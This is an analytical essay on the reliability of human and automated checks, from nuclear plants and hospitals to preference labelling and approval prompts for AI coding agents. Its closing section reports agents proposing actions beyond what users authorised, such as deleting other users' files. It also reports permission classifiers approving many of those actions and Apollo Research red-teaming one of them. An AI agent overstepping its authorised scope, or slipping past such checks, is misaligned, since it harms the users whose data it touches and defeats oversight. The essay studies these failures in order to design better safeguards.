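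An analyst also has to choose the level of dependence. The worksheet for SPAR-H, the method used earlier to estimate the error rate of one approval, assigns complete dependence to two actions by the same crew in the same place at about the same time. If a different crew takes the second action, dependence is moderate when the actions are close in time and low when they are not. The worksheet requires at least moderate dependence for a third checker and at least high dependence for a fourth.

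Suppose four reviewers would each miss 1% of harmful actions when working alone, and dependence on the earlier reviewers is low for the second, moderate for the third and high for the fourth. About 1 harmful action in 22,000 would get past all four, compared with 1 in 100 million if their errors were independent. Swain and Guttmann are stricter than this calculation and give no credit for more than two checkers.

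### Why two people miss the same thing

Shared equipment is one reason errors occur together. In an example from Swain and Guttmann, a technician uses the same test equipment to calibrate three instruments. If the technician had an independent 1% chance of miscalibrating each instrument, all three would be wrong once in a million times. But a single error in setting up the test equipment, which Swain and Guttmann give a probability of 1 in 100, can make all three wrong. They assume that nine times out of ten the technician will become suspicious when the second instrument also needs adjusting, so all three end up wrong once in 1,000 times.

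If an approval screen cuts off a long command before the dangerous part, no reviewer can see that part, so adding a second reviewer won't help catch it.

Similar people also make similar errors. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence between people with similar training, status and responsibilities. Two developers who learned that a folder called "tmp" is always safe to delete will both approve deleting it, even on the one server where somebody keeps customer files in it.

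Trust weakens the check further, because a checker who believes a colleague is reliable expects the work to be correct and may overlook an error in plain view. A supervisor checking a novice may instead expect errors and catch more of them. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a checker misses 5% of errors in an unusual, one-off check of this kind, compared with 10% in routine checks.

The first reviewer may check less carefully too, knowing that someone else will look. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of harmful actions, but each member of a pair misses 32%. Even if their misses were independent, both would miss about 10% of harmful actions, so the company would gain nothing by paying for a second reviewer.

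Checking in a different way can make a second check less dependent on the first. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone checking their own tax return. Adding a column of figures again in the same order is likely to repeat an error. Adding from the bottom up is safer, though a 3 that looks like an 8 could still be misread both times. If the person waits a day, the second calculation is practically independent of the first. But if they misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, they will probably read it the same way again, even after the wait.

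The equivalent for AI approvals would be to show one reviewer the command and the other a list of the files it would delete. Neither should see the other's decision before making their own.

### What second checks have achieved

Swain and Guttmann estimate that a checker misses 10% of errors when using a checklist or written procedure, 20% without one, and 1% when taking their own measurements. They based these figures on studies of factory inspection and their experience of weapons production, because they had no measurements from power plants. Xing and colleagues' rule of thumb is that an error rate is five times as high without a colleague's check, which also implies that a checker misses 20%.

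Swain and Guttmann describe an experiment by Harris and Chaney in which workers from an electronics plant found 45% of the defects in the first inspection and about another 15% in each of the next two. After the sixth inspection, they found almost nothing new. If each inspection had independently caught 45% of the defects, two rounds would have found about 70% and three about 83%, instead of 60% and 75%. Some defects were presumably harder to see than others, which would lead inspectors to miss the same ones even if they had never met. Swain and Guttmann warn against applying the result directly to power plants.

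Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. That is about one fewer error for every 1,200 medications. The researchers who ran the comparison questioned whether such a small effect was clinically relevant.

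*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports omitted doses in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions (4.2%) and a 30% lower risk with double-checking. That would imply a rate of about 6% without it. With only 11 cases, chance could explain the difference.

| Second check | Share of remaining errors that it missed |
|---|---|
| Estimate for a checker who takes measurements | 1% |
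| Estimate for a checker with a checklist | 10% |
| Estimate for a checker without one | 20% |
| Omitted doses in intensive care | 70% |
| Medication errors in the classic comparison | 71% |
| Second inspection of electronics | 73% |

The three results from practice are more than three times the worst estimate. They are close to each other partly by luck, since they come from different kinds of error and different kinds of comparison.

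A systematic review cited in the study of antimicrobial doses found insufficient evidence that double-checking medicines leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in the review did not define independent double-checking or did not measure how often nurses carried it out, so a weak result may mean that the nurses were not really checking twice. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that in practice a double check can be anything from two separate verifications to a "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse already knows the first one's answer. Reasons for poor adherence include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low.

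*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborn babies, produced a mixed result. The table shows how many units reported at least five medication errors a year, with and without a second person checking drugs during preparation.

| Drugs that a second person checked | Units | Reported five or more errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| None | 24 | 9 (38%) |
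| Only high-alert drugs | 35 | 24 (69%) |

Units that checked no drugs had 1.65 times the odds of frequent errors of units that checked every drug, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 5.36). Units that checked only high-alert drugs, which are especially dangerous if misused, had six times the odds of those that checked every drug. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none. Units with many errors may have introduced the checks in response, or they may have been better at recording errors.

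### Comparing two records

Double data entry avoids the problem of trust. Two people type the same records separately, and a computer flags every difference for someone to resolve, so an error goes unflagged only if both people type the same wrong thing.

That makes the method better suited to numbers than to preference labels. Suppose each typist independently gets 5 entries in 1,000 wrong, and when both get the same entry wrong, they type the same wrong value one time in ten. Only 1 entry in 400,000 would then contain an undetected error. A preference label has only one wrong value, so two wrong labels always match, and the rate would be 1 in 40,000. Typing errors are not always independent. If a handwritten 3 looks like an 8, both typists may enter 8, and the computer will not flag the error.

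Honest disagreement is a bigger obstacle in labelling. Slips explain so little of the disagreement in HH-RLHF that most flags would lead to arguments about which response was better.

### When a few pairs cause most of the errors

The majority of three was wrong only 0.7% of the time because every pair had the same 5% flip rate. Suppose instead that 90% of pairs have a flip rate of 1%, and the other 10% are so confusing that annotators flip 41% of the labels. The average flip rate is still 5%. The majority is almost never wrong on the easy pairs but is wrong 37% of the time on the confusing ones, so its overall error rate is 3.7%.

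In this example, voting removes about a quarter of the errors and triples the labelling cost. The annotators made the same errors because they were looking at the same confusing pairs, not because they influenced each other.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. Suppose Ana flips 2% of labels, and Ben and Carl each flip 20%. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 4.6% of the time, more than twice as often as Ana alone.

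If Ana chooses A while Ben and Carl choose B, the odds that A is correct are

$$\frac{0.98}{0.02} \times \left(\frac{0.20}{0.80}\right)^2 \approx 3$$

assuming that either answer was equally likely beforehand. Ana is therefore right three times out of four, although she lost the vote. In general, each vote should have a weight of $\ln((1-e)/e)$, where $e$ is that annotator's flip rate. Ana's weight is 3.9, and Ben and Carl have 1.4 each.

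The company doesn't know these flip rates at the start, but it can estimate them with a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. A common version starts with the majority's answers and measures how often each annotator departs from them. It then uses those rates to weight the votes, works out new answers, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. The method estimates each annotator's error rates separately for each correct answer, so it can detect an annotator who always clicks on the left and give their votes no weight.

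A short calculation shows why the company needs no answer key. If $a_{AB}$ is the share of pairs on which Ana and Ben agree, and their errors are independent, then

$$2a_{AB} - 1 = (1-2e_A)(1-2e_B)$$

The same holds for the other two pairs of annotators, which gives three equations for three unknown flip rates. Solving them for Ana gives

$$(1-2e_A)^2 = \frac{(2a_{AB}-1)(2a_{AC}-1)}{2a_{BC}-1}$$

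Ana agrees with Ben on 78.8% of pairs and with Carl on the same share. Ben and Carl agree with each other on 68%. From these rates, the formula gives a flip rate of exactly 2% for Ana.

The estimate depends on errors being independent as much as the vote does. Suppose Ben and Carl still flip 20% each, but mostly on the same pairs because both skim long answers, so they agree on 90% of pairs. The same formula now gives a flip rate of 18% for Ana and 5% each for Ben and Carl. The weighting would then favour Ben and Carl over Ana, even though she was the one who read the answers properly.

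Weighting also needs a lot of data. On 100 shared pairs, an annotator with a 1% flip rate makes about one error and one with a 2% rate makes about two. That difference is too small to tell them apart. The method is more useful for finding people who click at random than for ranking careful annotators.

### Three labels on one pair, or one on each of three pairs

A company that can afford three labels can have three annotators judge the same pair or have each judge a different pair. For learning a slight general tendency, such as a mild preference for answers that cite sources, a label with flip rate $e$ is worth about $(1-2e)^2$ of a perfect label (see the effect of noise on sample size in the section on theory). Three pairs with one label each are therefore worth about $3(1-2e)^2$ perfect labels, while one pair with a majority label is worth about $(1-2m)^2$, where $m$ is the probability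 that the majority is wrong.

| Flip rate | Three pairs, one label each | One pair, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.88 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 2.43 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 1.08 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Labeling new pairs is better than collecting more votes on the same pairs at every flip rate below one half, if new pairs cost nothing to produce and careful annotators would agree on each pair. The reward model already averages over errors as it learns from many pairs, so a majority vote on each pair is mostly redundant.

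Repeated labels can win when pairs are expensive. Let $c$ be the cost of preparing a new pair, measured in labels. A majority of three is the better buy when

$$\frac{(1-2m)^2}{c+3} > \frac{(1-2e)^2}{c+1}$$

At a flip rate of 20%, collecting three labels per pair and taking the majority vote is a better use of money than labeling new pairs once a pair costs more than 1.7 times as much as a label. The threshold rises to 9 times at a flip rate of 5% and 49 times at 1%. Two responses generated by a language model cost very little, so a company with careful annotators should nearly always buy new pairs. Majority votes might be the better purchase for cases that a doctor has to write by hand, if the annotators are careless.

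Repeated labels are also worth buying for test sets. At a flip rate of 5%, using the majority of three independent labels raises a perfect reward model's score from 95% to 99.3%. The company can save money by asking for a third label only when the first two disagree. This gives the same result as always collecting three labels, but at this flip rate it takes an average of only 2.1 labels per pair.

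A small share of the training pairs also needs repeated labels, so that the company can estimate each annotator's reliability. It should train on all of these labels, because keeping only the majority's choice makes a 3 to 0 vote look the same as a 2 to 1 vote, even though the 3 to 0 vote is better evidence of a clear difference.

### Errors and disagreements that voting makes worse

Voting reduces errors only when each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose 60% of annotators overlook the same false date near the end of a long response and therefore prefer it. A single label favours the wrong response 60% of the time, and larger panels do so more often:

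| Annotators per pair | Majority chooses the response that 60% prefer | Score difference a reward model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.6 |
| 11 | 75% | 1.1 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.9 |

The same figures apply when reviewers disagree because their preferences differ and nobody has made an error. Suppose 60% of people prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. Single labels preserve that split, and the reward model learns a mild preference for brevity. If the company trains only on the majority choices of 101-person panels, the model learns that brief answers are far better, because its training data contains almost no trace of the 40%.

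Under reliability weighting, someone who always prefers the detailed answer will look wrong nearly every time on pairs that differ mainly in length. If their estimated flip rate $e$ rises above one half, the weight $\ln((1-e)/e)$ becomes negative, and the method counts their vote for the detailed answer as evidence for the brief one.

A company can avoid mistaking differences in taste for slips by storing every label with an identifier for the annotator who gave it. An annotator who chooses the more detailed of two answers, and chooses it again when the same pair comes back a week later, probably prefers it. If several annotators do the same, their tastes differ from those of the other annotators, and the company should decide whether to serve both groups before deciding whose labels to discount.

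## Checklists, pauses and ways to undo an error

Instead of adding people to check the work, a company can change the task. It can prevent an error, catch it before it takes effect, or limit the damage. If a coding agent might delete a database, these would mean denying the agent permission to delete, making the developer type the database's name first, and keeping a backup. The three multiply together:

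$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{nobody catches it}) \times \text{damage}$$

Halving each factor would cut the expected harm to an eighth, provided that changing one doesn't affect the others. But a developer who knows there is a backup may read commands less carefully.

### Removing the opportunity for a slip

In a 1983 NRC guide to THERP, analysts work through a reactor's emergency procedure and decide which errors an operator could make at each step. One valve is the only one in its stairwell, so they rule out choosing the wrong valve. In the control room, coloured tape marks off a group of four switches, so an operator is very unlikely to pick the wrong group. But a similar switch sits next to the fourth, so the analysts allow for an operator turning the last three and that switch instead of the group's four. The layout helps prevent slips in both places, but the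 analysts still allow for the operator forgetting the step, a lapse that good layout does little to prevent.

The 1980 draft NRC handbook for THERP defines several kinds of limit on what an operator can do. Barrier limits physically stop a control from going too far, caution limits only warn, and conventional limits depend on training or custom. For a coding agent, a red warning is a caution limit and a team rule against touching live data is a conventional limit. A missing permission is a barrier limit, and it is the only one of the three that still works when nobody is paying attention.

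Anthropic has built one such barrier into Claude Code's automatic mode, which is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave the mode or run the command personally. People can still leak a password this way, but not by absent-mindedly clicking once.

### What a checklist can fix

A checklist helps people remember steps. The 1983 THERP handbook estimates how often someone omits any one item of a written procedure, depending on whether they tick the items off:

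| Use of the written steps | Up to 10 items | More than 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks off items correctly | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Has nothing to tick, or ticks incorrectly | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Does not use the written steps | 5 in 100 | 5 in 100 |

Over a ten-item list, the chance of omitting at least one item is about 1% with correct ticking, 3% without correct ticking and 40% if the person ignores the list. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using a list at all. Correct ticking means reading one item, doing it and ticking it before reading the next. The handbook assumes that people fail to do this half the time, which would double the omission rate per item on a short list to 2 in 1,000. All these figures are expert estimates. According to the handbook, the rates for people who use the written steps could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the rate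 for people who ignore them by a factor of five, so the estimates are too uncertain to establish how much ticking helps.

How a list divides the work also matters. In the 1983 guide, an operator who forgets a step that covers four switches forgets all four. An annotator with a single line for "check the sources in both responses" can miss both checks in the same way. With two lines, an annotator who forgets one would usually still do the other. But extra lines lengthen the list, and by the handbook's estimates people omit items from long lists about three times as often as from short ones.

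A list can also be wrong. Xing and colleagues describe a test procedure at a German plant that gave some control actions in the wrong order. Staff knew the right order and made only one error in about 1,200 performances. Someone with less experience, following the list exactly, would have got the order wrong every time.

Checklists do little to prevent wrong judgements. A checklist can remind a reviewer to check which server a command will run on, but the reviewer still has to understand what the command does. Training is more likely to help with that. In an experiment by Goodstein that Xing and colleagues cite, one group of chemical plant operators practised applying diagnostic rules and another got no instruction. The groups did equally well on faults they had already seen. On new faults, the group with the rules averaged 5.5 correct diagnoses and the other group 2.5.

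A ticked box also doesn't prove that anyone did the check. In a study reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, observers on 60 airline flights recorded 899 deviations from correct practice, including 194 in the use of checklists (about three per flight) and 391 in monitoring. The pilots were professionals with an observer in the cockpit, so annotators working alone at home are unlikely to be more disciplined. An annotator can tick "I have read both responses" without reading them. Asking for a detail that appears only near the end of each response would make this harder.

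### The dispute over surgical checklists

The best-known test of whether checklists save lives comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patient outcomes at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they adopted a 19-item checklist. Surgical teams paused to go through it before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. Deaths fell from 1.5% of about 3,700 patients to 0.8% of about 4,000, and complications fell from 11% to 7%.

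The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during the same months could explain part of the fall, as could staff knowing that researchers were recording the results. A drop of nearly half would also be a surprisingly large effect for a list of reminders.

In 2014, Urbach and colleagues published a much larger study of 101 Ontario hospitals that had introduced surgical checklists. They compared more than 200,000 operations in the three months before and the three months after. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The odds of death could plausibly have fallen by as much as 20% or risen by as much as 3%. This range rules out an effect in Ontario as large as the one reported in 2009, but not a modest benefit.

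Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a leader in patient safety, replied in an editorial that the Ontario teams had probably not really used the checklist, although their hospitals reported that nearly all of them did. The province required hospitals to publish how often they used it, which gave them a reason to record it as done even when it wasn't. By contrast, the hospitals in the 2009 study had local teams to introduce the checklist and train staff. Three months may also be too short for habits to change.

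This explanation is plausible and fits the deviations observers saw in cockpits, but it is hard to disprove, because anyone can blame a disappointing result on staff who did not use the list properly. Whether or not it is correct, a company that orders reviewers to complete a checklist and then counts the ticks is following Ontario's approach and shouldn't expect the 2009 results.

### Which errors people notice

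Without a checklist or a colleague, people have to notice their own errors. Xing and colleagues summarise an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which 48 nuclear engineering students carried out emergency tasks using on-screen controls. The students worked without time pressure or a supervisor to help them.

| Error | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Opened the wrong screen | 93% |
| Confused one control mode with another | 80% |
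| Selected an operation but did not carry it out | 71% |
| Performed the wrong operation | 60% |
| Selected the wrong device | 50% |
| Performed an operation inadequately | 50% |
| Never selected the operation | 5% |
| Acted too late | 2% |

An appendix to the same draft gives the last two rates as zero, so the 5% and 2% are uncertain. Either way, they are far lower than the rates for the other errors.

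Someone who opens the wrong screen sees something unexpected and goes back, but someone who skips a task sees nothing wrong with the next one. Whether people correct an error seems to depend more on whether they can see it than on whether it is an omission. Students corrected 71% of the omissions in which they had already selected the operation, presumably because the unfinished operation left something on the screen to remind them.

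Professionals in harder scenarios did worse overall. In a simulator study by Massaiu and Holmgren, five US crews handled emergencies with several malfunctions at once, making 65 errors and correcting 13. The draft's breakdown by type adds up to only 12 corrections, but it suggests that crews corrected about 30% of errors in detection and execution and about 12% of errors in understanding and decisions. With so few corrections, that gap could be due to chance, though a real difference would make sense because someone who has misunderstood a situation sees nothing to correct. The crews were also working in an unfamiliar control room, and the study does not establish how many of the 52 remaining errors they could have corrected.

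An omission can even make the instruments look reassuring. At the Catawba nuclear plant in 1990, operators were slowly raising the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and watching three gauges for the first sign of a rise. Nobody had reconnected any of the gauges after welding work, so they showed no rise, and the operators overpressurised the system.

People can also explain away an obvious error. Kelly and Boring's course materials include a case from 1992, in which a physician at a clinic could not insert a radioactive source into the last of five tubes during radiation treatment and ended the session. All four staff members knew that a radiation alarm was flashing red, but they assumed it was faulty, reset it and sent the patient back to her nursing home with the source still inside her. It stayed there for almost four days. She died the day after it came out, and the NRC's medical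 consultant judged that the radiation had probably contributed to her death.

Scheduled checks are a better way to find omissions than relying on someone to notice them. Routine tests found nine of 17 maintenance errors in an international review of nuclear plants. Staff found three by chance, and five went unnoticed until the plant needed the equipment. In one case, a leak test required staff to close the valves on three emergency cooling lines, but the procedure did not tell them to restore the lines afterwards. Operators found the closed valves the next day by following a separate procedure for checking the system.

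A developer could use a similar list after an agent finishes a job. If the agent received temporary administrator access, for example, one item on the list would be to check whether anyone has removed it. A reviewer who approves individual commands is unlikely to notice that this step was missed, because the reviewer sees only the commands that the agent issues.

### Measures for annotators

Randomising which response appears on the left takes little effort and stops slips from favouring one kind of response, but it does not prevent them. Suppose annotators who mean to press the left button press the right one instead 2% of the time, and make the opposite slip 0.2% of the time. If the longer response is always on the right, it will get 50.9% of the labels when the two are equally good. Shuffling brings that back to 50%, although 1.1% of labels are still not what the annotator intended. The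 benefit of shuffling follows from arithmetic, so it does not need a trial with annotators.

The buttons themselves should stay where they are. People bring expectations to any control, which is why Kelly and Boring ask their students which way they would turn a knob to move a pointer. An annotator who has pressed the left button for the left-hand response a thousand times has learned to expect that pairing, and moving the buttons would cause the slips that the company wants to avoid.

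Asking annotators to confirm their choices may miss many errors. In the closest evidence from labelling, Wu's participants failed to notice 91% of the choices that had been swapped. Another of Kelly and Boring's cases shows how a confirmation can be useless even when people perform it conscientiously.

In 1991, a hospital physicist picked up the wrong patient's chart and typed its settings into a radiation machine. The physicist and a doctor then checked the machine's printout against the same chart. The two matched because the settings had come from that chart, so they began the treatment. An observer happened to ask how long it would take. The doctor said about a minute and a half, but the physicist said more than 400 seconds. The doctor then looked at the chart again and saw that it belonged to someone else.

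A message such as "You chose B. Confirm?" has the same weakness as comparing the printout with the chart. The two numbers exposed the error because they came from different sources. A labelling screen could do something similar by asking annotators to choose A or B and then to rate, on a separate scale, how much better A or B was. If annotators slip independently on each answer once in 1,000 times, the two answers will conflict in about one comparison in 500, and both will be wrong in only one in a million. But an annotator who confuses A with B before answering will still get both wrong.

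Collecting strength ratings only to catch slips takes a lot of time. At three seconds each, 20,000 extra ratings take about 17 hours and correct around 20 misclicks, which is 50 minutes of work per corrected label. A company that already collects strength ratings can run the check without this extra work. The case for the check comes from double data entry, and I know of no published trial with annotators.

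An edit window takes up annotators' time only when they use it. In the simulator study, crews began their corrections between 2 and 35 minutes after the error. If annotators are similar, they would notice many errors too late to use a "back" button that works only until the next pair loads, but they could correct most errors if it worked until the end of the batch. That range comes from control rooms, though, and annotators will notice a misclick they feel under their finger within seconds.

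Labelling projects have used repeat items to measure consistency, but whether annotators make fewer errors after seeing their own contradictions is an open question. The evidence for session limits is also indirect. Agreement among the students who labelled Setswana tweets fell from batch to batch, but nobody compared them with students who worked shorter sessions. The evidence that a half-hour break helps comes from Mackworth's laboratory.

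### Approving plans and irreversible actions

In real use, people reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its individual commands, but that doesn't show they catch the dangerous plans. Mitchell and colleagues also report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Approval should therefore cover only the actions the plan names, and the agent should have to ask again before departing from the plan.

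Seeing the whole plan can reveal conflicts that people miss when they approve each step separately. At the Braidwood nuclear plant in 1990, staff were running two tests at once. One engineer told a worker to close a vent valve. Before the worker had finished, another engineer ordered a different valve opened for the second test. Each order was correct for its own test, but together they caused hot, pressurised water to burst out through the vent and spray three people.

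Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then presents all the changes together. This suits code edits, which a developer can discard, but not a payment or a published password, because the harm is done before the reviewer sees it.

Companies could reserve prompts for irreversible actions. Suppose 2% of a million actions are irreversible, including 40 of the 100 harmful ones. Reviewers would then see 20,000 prompts, of which 1 in 500 would be harmful instead of 1 in 10,000. In the earlier model of a reviewer who weighs misses against needless refusals, the miss rate would fall from 90% to 42%, and 17 irreversible harmful actions would get through instead of 36. The other 60 harmful actions would run without a prompt, so the company would need a way to reverse them. The model is based on research into rare targets, but the numbers of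 irreversible actions are invented.

Sorting the actions is harder than it looks. Anthropic notes that uploading the same code can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code is sent. A deletion can be undone only while a backup exists.

Fewer prompts would also make it practical for a company to force a pause before the "approve" button becomes active. Five seconds on each of 20,000 prompts adds up to 28 hours, compared with almost 1,400 hours for a million. The command should stay on the screen during the pause. In an experiment by Speier and colleagues, interruptions improved simple decisions but made complex ones slower and less accurate, so a pop-up quiz while someone is reviewing a difficult command might do more harm than good. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on, but they don't test these with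 agents.

### Undo or confirm

A confirmation prompt interrupts every action to catch a few errors, and people get used to clicking through it. An undo function avoids the interruption and can help with mistakes as well as slips. A developer who wrongly believes that a command is safe will still believe that when asked to confirm it, but may notice the damage afterwards and undo it.

Suppose a company can reverse 70% of harmful actions in time. If reviewers miss 86.4% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the share that does lasting harm is

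$$0.864 \times (1 - 0.70) = 0.26$$

To get the same result without an undo function, reviewers would have to catch 74% of harmful actions instead of 13.6%.

Undo may make people careless. If relying on it raised the testers' miss rate to 95%, lasting harm would still be only 28.5%. But if careful reviewers who normally missed 10% relaxed until they missed 40%, lasting harm would rise from 10% to 12%. Undo is therefore more worth adding where review is already poor.

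An undo option has to last long enough for people to notice the error. None of the crews' corrections began within two minutes, so an undo button that disappears after ten seconds would have been gone before any of them started. Keeping deleted files for 30 days, or copying a database before each change, gives people time to report that their data is missing. The agent must not have permission to delete those copies.

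Some actions, such as disclosing a secret, can't be undone, so they still need a confirmation. The radiation case suggests that the developer could first enter which database they expect the agent to change, and only then see the command. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people commit to an answer in advance like this, to keep them from simply agreeing with the agent. They also warn that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Direct comparisons of undo and confirmation for AI agents are missing, so the case for undo rests on these calculations and on how people recover from errors in control rooms.

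### Planted test cases

A company can measure whether reviewers are paying attention by planting harmful requests among the real ones, as Anthropic's study of testers shows. Anthropic did not tell the testers what they had missed or check whether they improved, so the study does not show whether planting requests also makes reviewers more attentive.

Planted cases might help simply by making harmful requests more common. If 1 prompt in 100 were a planted danger, the model's miss rate would fall from 90% to 16%, provided reviewers took planted and real dangers equally seriously. Reviewers would also refuse 16% of harmless commands, which few developers would tolerate. Frequency alone is not enough, since forbidden permissions were common in Vance and colleagues' study and students still became worse at rejecting them.

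Feedback could help, but the evidence from other fields is mixed. In Mackworth's experiments, it reduced the decline in attention. In studies of rare targets, people who learned after every answer whether they were right became even more reluctant to report a target. A reviewer who sees "correct, this was harmless" a hundred times in a row learns to approve. Giving feedback only on planted cases would avoid that, and the company seldom knows the right answer for the others anyway.

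The effect would probably need refreshing. Ha and Seong trained 15 graduate students to handle simulated reactor accidents. In one scenario, their detection failure rate fell from 45% to 14% after training, rose to 28% six months later, and fell to 4% after retraining.

Measuring one reviewer's miss rate takes a long time. A reviewer who catches 30 planted cases in a row could still have a miss rate of 10%. At 200 prompts a day with 1 in 100 planted, collecting those 30 cases would take three working weeks.

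Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed case should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve their scores instead of serving the purpose of the measure. Reviewers whose pay depended on catching planted cases would learn what those cases look like, and might catch every fake deletion while approving a real one. The company should therefore vary the cases and draw them from real incidents. It must also ensure that test commands never run, even when approved, and keep those approvals out of the agent's training data.

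## Automated checkers alongside human reviewers

A program that checks an agent's actions doesn't get tired, and if its errors differ from a person's, the two together should miss much less than either alone. In Anthropic's test, which used clearly dangerous commands, human review alone missed 86% of them, an automated check alone missed 11%, and the two together missed 10%, only one percentage point less than the automated check alone. In an independent test on vaguer tasks, automated checkers approved more than half of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

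### What the testers and the classifier each caught

Claude Code's automated check is a language model classifier that allows or blocks each proposed action. Anthropic ran it on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that its paid testers saw. The classifier alone caught 800 of them, and a tester alone caught 6.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
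| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. In the earlier example of a million actions with 100 harmful ones, the classifier alone would let 11 through. Adding people as attentive as the testers would lower that to about 10.4, but they would have to answer a million prompts.

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of 6. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming that Anthropic did not reuse a small set of commands. On THERP's scale, where 0 is independence and 1 is complete dependence, the estimate is about 0.6, slightly above the value for high dependence. Because it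 rests on only six refusals, any value from 0.2 to 0.8 is plausible.

Fatigue can't explain the overlap, because the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Some commands probably looked more harmless than others to both people and the classifier.

### Why the classifier misses dangerous actions

Many actions, including reading files and editing code inside the project folder, never reach the classifier, according to Anthropic's engineering article on the automatic mode. Other actions go through a quick first stage that errs toward blocking. In a test on employees' real work, this stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage, which reasons about the actions the first one flags, reduced that rate to 0.4%.

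That second look also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than an employee wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a checker would needlessly block 4,000 of every million harmless actions. The agent receives each refusal and usually finds another way to do the job, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The error rate would be hard to tolerate if every block interrupted a person.

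In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. The person who wrote the request is well placed to catch such errors of judgement, provided they read the approval prompt. Anthropic concedes that for someone who already reviews every action carefully, the classifier is "arguably a regression".

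Developers can improve a classifier for all its users at once, which they can't do with human attention. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the automatic mode with artificial examples of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

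### Requests that leave out a rule

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request does not mention this limit. The agents often proposed deleting other people's files too. The checkers approved 54% of such out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

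Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose files or jobs the agent could change and in which part of the system. They had the checkers judge the same actions again, with and without the sentence:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the rule | Authorised actions blocked, without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
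| Codex | 92% → 20 to 26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so closer reading would not have helped the checker. A stronger model did not reliably help either. With one, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to give a verdict and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Needless blocks on another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

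The checkers also made errors. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so a checker can be inconsistent even without fatigue. Even when the rule was stated, Codex's checker sometimes rated an action as poorly authorised and approved it anyway because the damage seemed limited.

Stating the rule helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete. A real user might forget one of the limits, and Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete rules.

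Having people set limits in advance and a machine check individual actions worked poorly in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), although the results above suggest that approach. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

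The group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, while people who approved each action blocked about 60% and automated review blocked 54%. The rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

"Ask" was often a sensible choice because three of the four categories contained both necessary and unwanted actions. A rule against all deletion would also have blocked the deletions the user wanted. The sentences in Yang and colleagues' experiment were more precise because they specified whose files the agent could delete.

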